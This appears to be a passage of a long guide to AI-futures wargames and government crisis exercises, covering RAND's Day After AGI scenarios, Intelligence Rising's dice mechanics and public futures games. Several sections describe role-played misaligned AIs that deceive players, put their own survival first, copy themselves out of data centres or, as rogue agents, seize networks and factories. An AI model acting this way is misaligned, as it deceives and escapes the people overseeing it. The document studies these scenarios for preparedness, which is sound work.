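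The biggest difference is that one person plays the AI. Adler, who had this role, began by rolling dice to find out what his character wanted. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. The roll reflects the project staff's belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

Intelligence Rising has no player in the role of the AI. The teams build the AI, and a safety roll at the end determines whether it is dangerous. That suits a game about whether companies will pay for safety while they are racing. In the AI Futures exercise, the player in the AI role can lie, bargain and wait, so the exercise can also explore whether anybody would notice that the AI was working against them. Drawing the AI's goals by dice helps, because experienced players would refuse to trust an AI that was hostile in every run.

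### Who should play the AI

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would by definition think of plans that the person playing it can't. Adler wrote that his plans were "probably all worse" than a real superintelligence's. Designers can narrow this gap in a few ways, each with a drawback.

The simplest way to handle the AI's actions is to let its player name an aim without explaining the method. For example, the player might say, "I copy myself out of the company's data centre", and the facilitator assumes the AI succeeds if any plausible method exists. The player's technical skill then no longer limits the AI, but the facilitator has to decide how powerful the AI is.

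Organisers can also show the AI player more information, such as every other team's secret moves, or have more people play the AI. One reader of the megagame critique suggested having an online audience play it together, since a crowd can work on more things at once than the teams in the room.

The critique proposes that the AI's players begin almost as spectators and gain abilities as companies release better models, while keeping their current abilities secret from everyone else. It also shows why the players need a clear briefing. In The Endgame's test run, some people took the AI team for a conscious superintelligence and others for a group of criminals using stolen models, which call for quite different defences.

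Whoever plays the AI should know how companies train and guard their systems, and should be willing to deceive colleagues during the game. Two or three people are probably better than one, because a security engineer and a diplomat will look for different weaknesses. The facilitator should not also play the AI, because they know everyone's secrets and would be ruling on their own plans.

In The Treacherous Turn (2023), a tabletop role-playing game, the players jointly control a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. They plot together while a game master plays the humans trying to stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, announced the game in *The Treacherous Turn is finished* and recommended it as an enjoyable way to look for weaknesses in AI safety from the AI's side. Its designers put fun first because they thought nobody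 would learn anything from a dull game. The rules, available from the game's *Downloads* page, come with a short introductory scenario about a game-playing AGI that finds itself in an unfamiliar kind of game.

Several people play the AI's side in The Treacherous Turn, which makes the game good for generating plans. It's much weaker at showing how people would respond, because one person invents the reactions of every government, company and police force, and also decides whether they work.

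When a human plays the AI, success is more informative than failure. If an ordinary person finds a plan that gets past alert opponents, and the experts present agree that each step was realistic, a more capable system could presumably find it too. A player's failure is very weak evidence that a superintelligence would also fail.

### Ways of deciding what happens

Rules can settle some outcomes in advance. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) recounts how Prussian officers tried to write rigid rules for calculating the results of battles. After Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, wargaming spread to other countries, and looser methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular. Rigid rules treat every team alike, and anyone can inspect them before play. They fail when a player does something their author didn't foresee, which happens all the time in a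 game about AGI.

Dice add chance to the rules, so players can't treat a plan as certain to work. They also let a facilitator rule on an unlikely action without forbidding it, though someone still has to set the odds.

In a matrix game, the players' arguments help decide whether an action succeeds. The player who represents Washington might say that she orders a company to stop training its model and that it obeys because its data centres depend on federal permits. The other players could object that the company would keep training while it fought the order in court. In one common version, the facilitator then rolls two dice, adds one for each good argument in favour and subtracts one for each good argument against. The order succeeds if the total is 7 or more. Without any arguments, this happens 58 per cent of the time. One more good argument for than against raises the chance to 72 per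 cent, and one more against than for lowers it to 42 per cent.

This method uses what everybody in the room knows, and it leaves a record of reasons that can be more useful than the result. It's slow, though, and it favours people who argue well. The name can also be confusing, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" for a different method, in which the adjudicator uses tables to help weigh the resources behind each action.

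The last method is free judgement by one or more experts, which is quick and can handle any move. Larger wargames often give the judging to a separate group called a white cell, so that players don't suspect the facilitator of bias.

It is also the method most open to a criticism by Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College. In *Adjudication* (2013), he argues that the usual methods give unreliable results on new problems, where people have little experience or data. He attributes this to two mistakes by designers, who assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are really the dominant players, and who treat the players' decisions as the game's main output.

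His examples are information warfare and regional nuclear conflict, but AGI fits the description better than either. An umpire ruling on a tank battle can consult records of earlier ones, but has only an opinion to go on when ruling on whether an AGI can escape from a data centre. Each team in Intelligence Rising controls its own two actions, while the facilitator decides the results of all eight actions taken by the teams. In the Paris game, the facilitator ruled that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely, which was in effect a move on China's behalf that the Chinese team hadn't made.

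Downes-Martin criticises games that explore new situations, and exempts those that teach officers about situations the teachers understand well. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but the exemption hardly applies to it, because nobody understands the arrival of AGI well enough to teach it in that sense. Three people who had also helped design the game facilitated all 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, and that they differed over how to rule on matters such as a nationalisation or the safety of an advanced system.

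If the adjudicator is a player, organisers should record the adjudicator's moves as carefully as everyone else's. For each important ruling, a note-taker can write down the decision, the reason and the most plausible alternative. When a ruling will decide how the game ends, two experts can each write down how likely they think the outcome is before discussing it. If one writes 20 per cent and the other 70, the players learn that experts disagree widely about the outcome, which is more useful to know than the result of the dice roll.

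### What the dice assume

The slides for Intelligence Rising state that the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice and that a 5 or 6 is a success. They don't state how many successes an action needs, which greatly affects its chance of working. If one is enough, an action fails only when every die shows 4 or less, so its chance of working with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. The table compares this with a rule that requires two successes.

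| Dice | One success needed | Two successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |

Suppose a company has four units of talent and rolls one die for each, with a one in three chance of success per die. If a project needs only one success, the company does better by spreading its talent over four projects, which yields 1.3 discoveries on average, than by putting all four units on one project, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of a single discovery. A small laboratory with one unit still has a one in three chance of a discovery. If a project needs two successes, the small laboratory can never discover anything, and the large company can do so only by putting at least two units on the same project. A designer who wants to use the game to explore whether AI will concentrate power in the biggest companies therefore partly determines the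 answer by choosing how many successes a project needs.

High odds of success and long turns can also combine to make ties common. Suppose two companies are one step from AGI, each rolls four dice, and one success is enough. There is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them reaches AGI this turn and a 64 per cent chance that both do, so when anyone succeeds, both succeed about two times in three. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often reach transformative AI together, which they summarise as "winners take all". With these odds, a two-year turn would be enough to produce that pattern, because systems finished in the first and last months count as simultaneous, even though a 23-month lead could be decisive in reality.

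Rolling separately for the safety of each team's system also assumes that the systems would fail for unrelated reasons. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two developers and 51 per cent with three. But if every company relied on the same flawed safety method, their systems would tend to fail together, and a second developer would add much less danger. A single roll for all the systems would represent that case better.

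The same goes for the dice roll that set the goals of Adler's character. If four of the six results lead to a misaligned AI, the designer has set the chance of misalignment at 67 per cent.

Designers can't avoid making such claims, but they can check them before the first run by writing out each roll as a sentence and showing it to people who know the subject. For example, an AI researcher can dispute the statement "A company that puts a quarter of its researchers on this has a one in three chance of success within two years", but not the instruction "Roll one die".

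### Short and long versions

A game of Intelligence Rising usually takes four to five hours. An abbreviated version takes about three, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios they had worked hard on a shorter version, but "it just doesn't work".

The game's structure suggests why. Four half-hour turns take two hours, and the introduction and debrief take most of another hour. The four turns cover eight years and two American elections, enough time for teams to sign a treaty, benefit from it and be tempted to break it. With only two turns, most of the technology tree would go unused, and a team that broke a promise would hardly have time to face the consequences.

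A designer may have to leave out resources to make a game quick to learn. The Endgame had three rounds, and Phoenix needed rules that forty people could learn very quickly, so he left resources out. A company could announce a new model or a state could launch a cyberattack just by saying so, if the game master allowed it. Players couldn't tell how much they could do in one action. The megagame critique recommends limiting players' actions with five resources: chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital.

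Players don't necessarily learn more from longer games. One person who had spent more than six hours in an AI Futures exercise thought they had learned about as much from a similar game that took an hour and a half. That is only one opinion, but it's reasonable if the main lesson is how quickly a race can get out of control. When time is short, a game on a narrower subject will probably work better than a rushed game about the whole race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think policymakers could benefit from games about specific risks.

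Players don't have to travel for online games, but they give them less of their attention. Gruetzemacher complained to Axios that people "work on emails or something". He and his colleagues also found that players were less inventive online, and that facilitators struggled to follow the story across many video calls and private messages.

### Faults that show in play

Facilitators have to rule too quickly. If four teams each submit two policy actions and a research allocation, the facilitators have twelve rulings to make in a half-hour turn. Setting aside ten minutes for them leaves 50 seconds each, including time to narrate the outcome. The player who compared the short and long games wished that the results had depended more on the quality of people's strategies and less on what the game master could work out in a hurry. A second adjudicator would help, as would settling routine research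 with dice and saving discussion for the two or three actions that could change the game.

Many players can't portray an opponent. The players of Intelligence Rising came mostly from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found them more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese officials or executives, though they doubt that the more comfortable players were more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching to a president of the other party after an election. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, but that knowledge doesn't help them portray an opponent. The designers' character sheets help a little. If a game's conclusions depend on China's choices, organisers should find at least one player who has studied Chinese politics, just as RAND's social scientists used regional specialists in the 1950s. If they can't, they should report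 the Chinese team's choices as a Western guess.

A rule that forces the race is the hardest fault to see from inside a game. Intelligence Rising is meant to model race-like conditions, and many of its rules encourage racing. Research brings talent that makes more research possible. The facilitator can introduce discoveries by companies that nobody is playing, so the four teams can't be sure of stopping progress even if they all agree to. The slides list two ways for a team to win and two ways for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly" zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss.

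Players can still resist, and some have agreed to pause before the last step. The designers report that this often led to better endings, but a player who cares about winning has little reason to propose a pause.

The megagame critique considers having no victory conditions but rejects the idea because players would find the game unsatisfying. It prefers to give each team its own goals and make everyone else lose if the AI achieves its goals. Organisers could also test how much the rules matter by adding a shared victory for a verified pause in half of their runs and comparing how often teams race with and without it. Before anyone plays, a designer should at least be able to write out a series of legal moves by which all the teams slow down and none of them loses, because without one even wise players will race.

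## Running a crisis exercise for governments and companies

In a crisis exercise, the organisers write the crisis beforehand, and officials or executives work out how to respond. This lets the organisers give the same crisis to one group after another and compare the responses. It also takes much less of busy people's time than a race game, where any crisis comes from the players' own actions.

RAND, whose staff built the Cold War games of the 1950s, now runs the Day After AGI series, in which people play senior American officials who have two hours to advise the president on a crisis involving advanced AI. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play. That comes to 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

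Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. AGI's effects are so uncertain that the American government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. Policy will more probably develop in response to crises, and the government can at least prepare for those. The exercises therefore aim to identify the questions officials would need answered, the capabilities they would wish they had, and the "playbooks", or plans of action, that somebody should have written.

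### RAND's two-hour procedure

Ten to sixteen players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players don't need to prepare, which makes it easier to recruit senior people and to repeat the exercise with different groups.

The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead. Unless the briefing states otherwise, politics, technology and known weaknesses in computer systems are much as they are today, so nobody has to learn an invented world. The exercise then runs as follows:

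1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of the government's aims, the options that the players' imaginary staff have prepared, and the likely consequences. The players recommend a course of action to the president.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the players discuss what to do now.
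4. The players look back at their first recommendations. In some runs, the facilitator also asks what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage, which is called backcasting.

This is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame because the organisers write both briefings in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn doesn't change the second briefing.

A two-hour exercise leaves little time for each player to speak. If the organisers spend ten minutes on the rules, fifty on each of two turns and ten on looking back, and each turn includes a ten-minute briefing, twelve players have 40 minutes to talk per turn, or a little over three minutes each. The facilitator will have to interrupt long speeches and ask quiet players direct questions, such as "What does the Treasury need from us?"

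RAND asks for only "light roleplay". Players represent the interests of their office, but they aren't bound by those interests and don't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. This suits people who dislike acting, but it doesn't settle Schelling's question of whether a player is showing what a defence secretary would do or what one ought to do. Organisers who care about the difference can ask each player to write one sentence about what the official would do and one about what the official ought to do at the end of a turn.

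The note-takers' work matters most for the results. They record the issues on which the players' decisions depend, and the capabilities and playbooks that players request or only imply they need. Suppose the treasury secretary in the exercise says, "I can't tell you whether closing the payment system for a day would start a bank run." The issue is how much harm a shutdown would do. The missing capability is a quick way to estimate that harm, and the missing playbook is a plan for reopening the banks. The player hasn't asked for any of these, so a different note-taker might have taken the remark as just a complaint.

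RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and compile the lists in the after-action report. Organisers who copy this method should mark which needs the players stated and which the analysts inferred.

### The original Day After exercises

RAND developed the method in the early 1990s to explore how Washington might respond to the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. The 239 participants included officials, congressional staff, defence consultants and journalists. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as the president's advisers and wrote him a memo after each of three steps.

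The first step was "The Day Of", when something changed the nuclear situation, such as a new nuclear power threatening its neighbours. The second was "The Day After", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, the players went back months or years to "The Day Before" and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or made it less harmful.

The researchers had considered other methods, and their reasons for rejecting them still hold. Reading the published literature would have limited them to the few people who publish. Interviews would have taken too long. They decided against a questionnaire partly because they had no random sample, and percentages would have made the results look more precise than they were. They rejected a game between two sides because each game might have developed differently, making it hard to compare the groups' strategies, and because they would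 have been too busy running the games to watch the players.

Millot and colleagues did not claim that their findings had statistical weight, but they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. That seems reasonable to expect from a scripted exercise with many well-chosen players.

In 1995 RAND used the method to study attacks through computer networks. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report six runs of an exercise about a crisis between the United States and Iran around 2000 in *Strategic Information Warfare*. They concluded that a government might not know who was attacking it, or even whether it was under attack, since an accident or a bored hacker could cause similar failures. The players broadly agreed that shutting down whole infrastructures would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anybody could do it in a crisis.

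The AGI exercises keep the first two steps and often leave out the third, "The Day Before". This saves time, but analysts then have to work out from the discussion what the government should do before a crisis. Players who have just struggled without a plan are well placed to say which plan would have been worth preparing. An organiser who can get three hours instead of two should probably spend the extra hour on this step.

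### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. In the first briefing, a massive cyberattack has hit networked equipment, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them.

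The second briefing takes place a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and the players don't know what the agents' goals are.

All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who was responsible for the attack, because the answer affected what they wanted from China. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further, and that help would be hard to get if the United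 States was mobilising against China.

Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually exclusive and conclude that the government needs a way to identify attackers quickly. By their own account, though, the government would adopt much the same policy towards China whether the attacker was a terrorist or a rogue AI. The main conflict is between treating China as the attacker and treating it as a partner. If so, officials could make their biggest decision once they knew whether China was responsible, which may be easier to establish than exactly who was.

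The players also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" seems too strong a term for isolating data centres, since hospitals and banks may rely on the same ones. The players themselves expected their emergency measures to do serious economic and social damage, and asked for estimates of how much.

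Unlike the players of 1995, all four groups wanted to shut down infected systems, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and for infrastructure they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The government would need help from the companies, many of them foreign, that make and operate the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case an attacker controlled the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

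It is worth repeating a scenario with new people because one group may notice a problem that others miss. In the second turn, all four groups recommended measures that depended on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need for this, and asked for a separate, trusted system. If RAND had run the scenario with only one of these groups, it would have had a three in four chance of missing the problem.

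Some disagreements remained at the end. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but agreed only that the government needed a message. Some players wanted citizens to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

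### Who was in the room

The four groups were very different from one another:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. Only six of the 39 players in the first three runs were current or former officials. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts.

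When separate groups of officials and young researchers both ask for a back channel to China, the idea is probably not just a habit of one profession. But Smith and colleagues usually state how many groups raised a point without identifying them, so a reader can't tell, for instance, whether the officials or the junior analysts thought of the compromised telephones. Organisers can fix this by numbering the runs and giving the numbers beside each finding.

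The researchers also changed the scenario and options slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible while an exercise is new, though it makes differences between the groups harder to interpret. For later runs, they suggest letting players identify the attacker quickly, or assuming the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. That would turn the exercise into what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game, and could show whether the capabilities the first players asked for would have helped. Later players might also receive finished playbooks to criticise.

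### The same procedure with other crises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about an AI race. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because its system has passed a threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

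The players' advice depended heavily on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety would accept a smaller lead over China in return for an understanding with it. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. An organiser using this scenario should have players write down their definition of AGI, and whether they believe in a first-mover advantage, before the first briefing. Otherwise it will be hard to tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

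Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they also recognised that they had to judge whether the company's claim was true. A government that provides funding and sensitive data before it can make that judgement gives the company a lot of power over the government.

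*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario about a pandemic and the misuse of AI in biology, with 119 participants. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help in a natural pandemic, so it is a better candidate than most for a no-regret measure. The players found it harder to judge whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and how far it should limit science and commerce for security.

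RAND also published reports on two other scenarios, Cyber Surprise in March 2026 and Business and Civil Society in April. In the second, people played leaders of businesses and civil society organisations, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). The change of roles matters because a committee of officials naturally looks for things the government can do.

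Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) follow up this idea in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, using evidence from five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and published research. They suggest that big customers, investors and insurers should demand safety measures from AI developers, and that unions and employers should plan for changes in work. Small companies that use AI could start by putting a named executive in charge of it, listing where they use it, and making sure people can override it in important decisions. These ideas are practical, but the paper combines the three kinds of evidence, so it isn't clear what the exercises added.

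*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, on which RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government then lost the influence it had when the problem came from a single company.

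The European players debated whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem, and wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for a crisis. The American groups had less reason to debate this because their first briefing described 26 deaths. The Europeans also faced having to act against a company their own government had promoted, which would mean admitting a mistake and losing money.

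Players in both the American and the European exercises repeatedly found that they depended on AI companies for technical knowledge. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most people who could analyse the rogue AI worked in the private sector. In Two Moonshots, the company asking for help was also the source of the claim that it had AGI. The European officials had to rely on the developer's assessment of how dangerous its model was. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information from developers. This has to happen before a crisis, because a government has little time to negotiate during one.

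### Exercises in Ottawa and Washington

Organisers who don't want to base the whole exercise on one crisis could copy the format of the scenario day that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

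CIGI presented five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI has hardly advanced. In another, AI is powerful but still short of AGI, and society has become dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence: rival powers each control one, a single actor controls the only one, or nobody controls it. CIGI chose the scenarios because they showed neglected risks, including unlikely ones, and asked participants, "What if they occurred?"

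Participants in this format considered the danger that whoever controls the most advanced AI could use it to rule everyone else. That danger would hardly come up in a two-hour discussion of a cyberattack. Participants recommended checks at three levels, to stop a chief executive and allies from taking control of a company's AI, a political or military faction from taking control of AI in a country, and any single country from taking control of it worldwide.

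The drawback of this format is that nobody has to make a decision and face an opponent's reply. One recommendation is that no one should develop AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. A team playing the US or Chinese government would have asked who runs this process and what happens to a country that ignores it.

CIGI's way of reporting is worth copying. CIGI let participants comment on a draft, and summarised the workshop discussion in an appendix, separately from the scenarios, which it had adapted from its background paper.

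On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Later they learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Some played American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, while others played foreign actors, including China. Dividing the roles this way lets players misread one another, which they can't do as members of a single committee.

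*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. It also seemed impossible to him to write a plan that covered all of them. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether plans exist, because any such plans would probably be classified. But his doubt that one plan could cover everything is a good reason to prepare smaller things that many plans would need, such as a list of people to call at each AI company.

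### Companies' own rehearsals

In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving an important AI system. Participants told Axios that responding to such an attack would take a different playbook from the one used for an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024).

In October 2026, Curi revealed rehearsals for a public revolt after an AI disaster. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were among those taking part. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and try to shut down AI quickly. They also expected the Democrats to struggle, because Congress understands AI poorly, the economy depends on data centre construction, and anyone can already download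 capable models.

OpenAI replied that its teams work through a range of scenarios to prepare for different circumstances, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since companies in many industries plan for disasters. But according to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Such planning prepares a company for a political contest, but doesn't show whether it could stop the disaster.

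The companies have good reason to expect such a contest. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 per cent of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development.

A company could adapt RAND's procedure to practise its technical and political responses. In the first turn, payment systems have failed in three countries, and a journalist asks whether the company's AI agents are responsible. The company's records are incomplete. The head of security wants to suspend all agents, while the head of sales points out that hospitals use them. In the second turn, the company learns from its records that the agents caused the failure, and a minister demands to see those records within the hour.

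The players should be the people who would make these decisions in a real crisis, including the engineer who can switch the agents off. A note-taker records when someone first proposes telling the government, who objects, and how long the group takes to find out who has the authority to order a shutdown. If the company also wants to rehearse the political reaction, it should ask outsiders such as a former legislator and a consumer advocate to write the public's demands. It could then repeat the exercise with real officials in another room, who know only what the company decides to tell them. The European exercises suggest that governments are weakest in this situation.

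### How the script shapes the answer

The way organisers write a crisis partly determines what the exercise finds. The main finding of Robot Insurgency is that officials need to identify an attacker quickly, but the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to consider who it was. Players most wanted to cooperate with China in the second turn, after they were told that AI agents threatening every country were responsible. If the organisers had instead confirmed a Chinese attack, the players would presumably have asked for something else. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to emphasise loss of control because the harm could be very large, even though it's unclear how it would happen.

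RAND's general answer, in Girven's words, is that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness." This is a good reply to the objection that AI agents probably won't seize factories next year, because a plan for an unlikely event can still be worth having. But it wouldn't satisfy a finance ministry. Backup systems for banking, food and health care are expensive, and deciding sensibly how much to spend on them requires some idea of how likely they are to be needed, which an exercise can't provide.

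Some results depend less than others on the script. In Two Moonshots, players heard the same briefing and gave opposite advice, so the briefing alone can't explain the difference. RAND also plans to look for needs that recur across its scenarios. That should make its findings less dependent on any one scenario, but if its researchers all overlook something, it will probably be missing from every scenario.

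The script can also affect how worried players are when they leave. Molander and colleagues noticed in 1995 that players almost always came to see the threat as more serious during the exercise, and that their own views had shifted the same way. Perhaps they had all learned something true, but several hours spent on a disaster with no good solution would probably have this effect even if the threat were small. Organisers could test this by sometimes including a false alarm, for example by revealing in the second turn of Two Moonshots that the company had exaggerated and didn't have AGI. Players who had already promised it money and classified data would learn that they had committed too early, which they couldn't learn from a crisis that only gets worse.

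A more thorough solution is to give the other side a player. When CSIS ran a Taiwan crisis exercise for members of Congress in July 2026, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The organisers then no longer control every event, but each run may unfold differently, which is the problem that discouraged Millot and colleagues from using two-sided games.

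Organisers can get some of the benefit of both approaches by writing several second turns. For Robot Insurgency, they could prepare three, each with a different culprit: China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The facilitator would draw one at random only after the players had committed to their first recommendations, because it would be hard for a facilitator who knew the culprit not to steer the first discussion towards it. With six runs, each version would come up about twice, which is too few to compare the versions closely. But the organisers would see which first-week decisions players regretted when China was guilty and when it wasn't.

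## Running a public futures game: Jane McGonigal's method

In a public futures game, members of the public write their own responses, and the organisers look for patterns in them. Exercises for officials and executives usually represent the public only as a line in the briefing or a falling number. Jane McGonigal, who directs games research at the Institute for the Future, a non-profit research group in California, has run public futures games since 2007. Her book *Imaginable* (2022) teaches readers to run their own.

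In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, McGonigal explained why she would rather ask people what they would do than rely on a computer model. Anyone who models a pandemic has to enter a figure for how many people will stay at home when told to, and the model can't correct a bad guess. People may know little about epidemics, but she thinks they know their own values and needs well enough to predict some of their behaviour. Most people can say today, for instance, whether they would parachute out of a plane for fun next year. That seems right for settled tastes, but it's less clear that people can predict how they would act when frightened, or when all their neighbours are doing the opposite.

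### From signals to actions

The method begins with "signals of change". A signal is a real, recent example of something that might become common, such as a news story about a new policy, technology or habit. McGonigal suggests looking for one every Friday and swapping finds with a friend. She distinguishes signals from "future forces", the large trends that experts already warn about, such as extreme heat. In Samuel's *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats* (2022), an interview for Vox, McGonigal gives the outbreaks in Wuhan, Italy and New York in early 2020 as examples of signals, and says most people saw each one as an isolated event.

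Next, the organisers write a scenario, usually set ten years ahead. McGonigal finds that people resist imagining big changes to their lives now, but relax when the date is a decade away. She opens a scenario like a video game, with the player waking up to a buzzing phone and an emergency alert from the government. The organisers also plan updates, which may come every hour in a two-day game and once or twice a week in a longer one. By 2022 she was trying ten-day games, played for an hour a day. Ten days gives people time to get past their obvious ideas, and more people can commit to ten days than to six weeks.

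Players then write for five minutes about a day in that future, as if it had already happened. They write as themselves, describing what they feel, do and need, and how they could help somebody else. Afterwards they count the concrete details, such as the weather or the colour of a truck. Anyone who finds only five details tries again, aiming for fifteen. Psychologists call imagining oneself in a future event "episodic future thinking".

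The players share their entries on a private social network and reply to one another. McGonigal appoints some players as "griefers", gamers' slang for people who spoil others' games, to wreck the solutions that other players propose. Reading strangers' entries also gives players practice in what she calls "hard empathy", the effort to understand people whose lives are unlike their own. For example, a player who sees no point in a universal basic income may read that another player would use it to give up a second job and see more of their children.

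Organisers might underestimate the work of sorting the answers. *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes surveys before and after play, a search for common themes, and long interviews with players about what they wrote. Ten or twenty researchers may read the material. Players of EVOKE, one of McGonigal's biggest games, wrote over 23,500 blog posts. At two minutes a post, one person would need about 780 hours to read them.

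The last step is to work back to the present. McGonigal asks players to look for dangers in any future they hope for ("shadow imagination") and for benefits in any future they fear ("positive imagination"). She would welcome a brain implant that cured severe depression, but asks who could afford it and what an authoritarian government might do with it. An organiser could then ask players which rules on access people should demand now.

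Some of the actions are personal. One woman filed for divorce after noticing that her husband didn't appear in any of her journal entries. She learned a lot about her marriage from the entries, but they probably contain very little information about the future, and the same may be true of other players' entries.

### Superstruct, 2008

Superstruct ran for six weeks from 6 October 2008 and was set in 2019. According to the Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008), the story began with a fictional supercomputer's prediction that five "superthreats" would make humans extinct in 23 years. In *World's First Massively Multiplayer Forecast Game*, Slashdot reader krou listed them as Quarantine (pandemic disease), Ravenous (the collapse of the food system), Power Struggle (a contest over energy), Outlaw Planet (surveillance and lost liberties) and Generation Exile (a huge increase in refugees).

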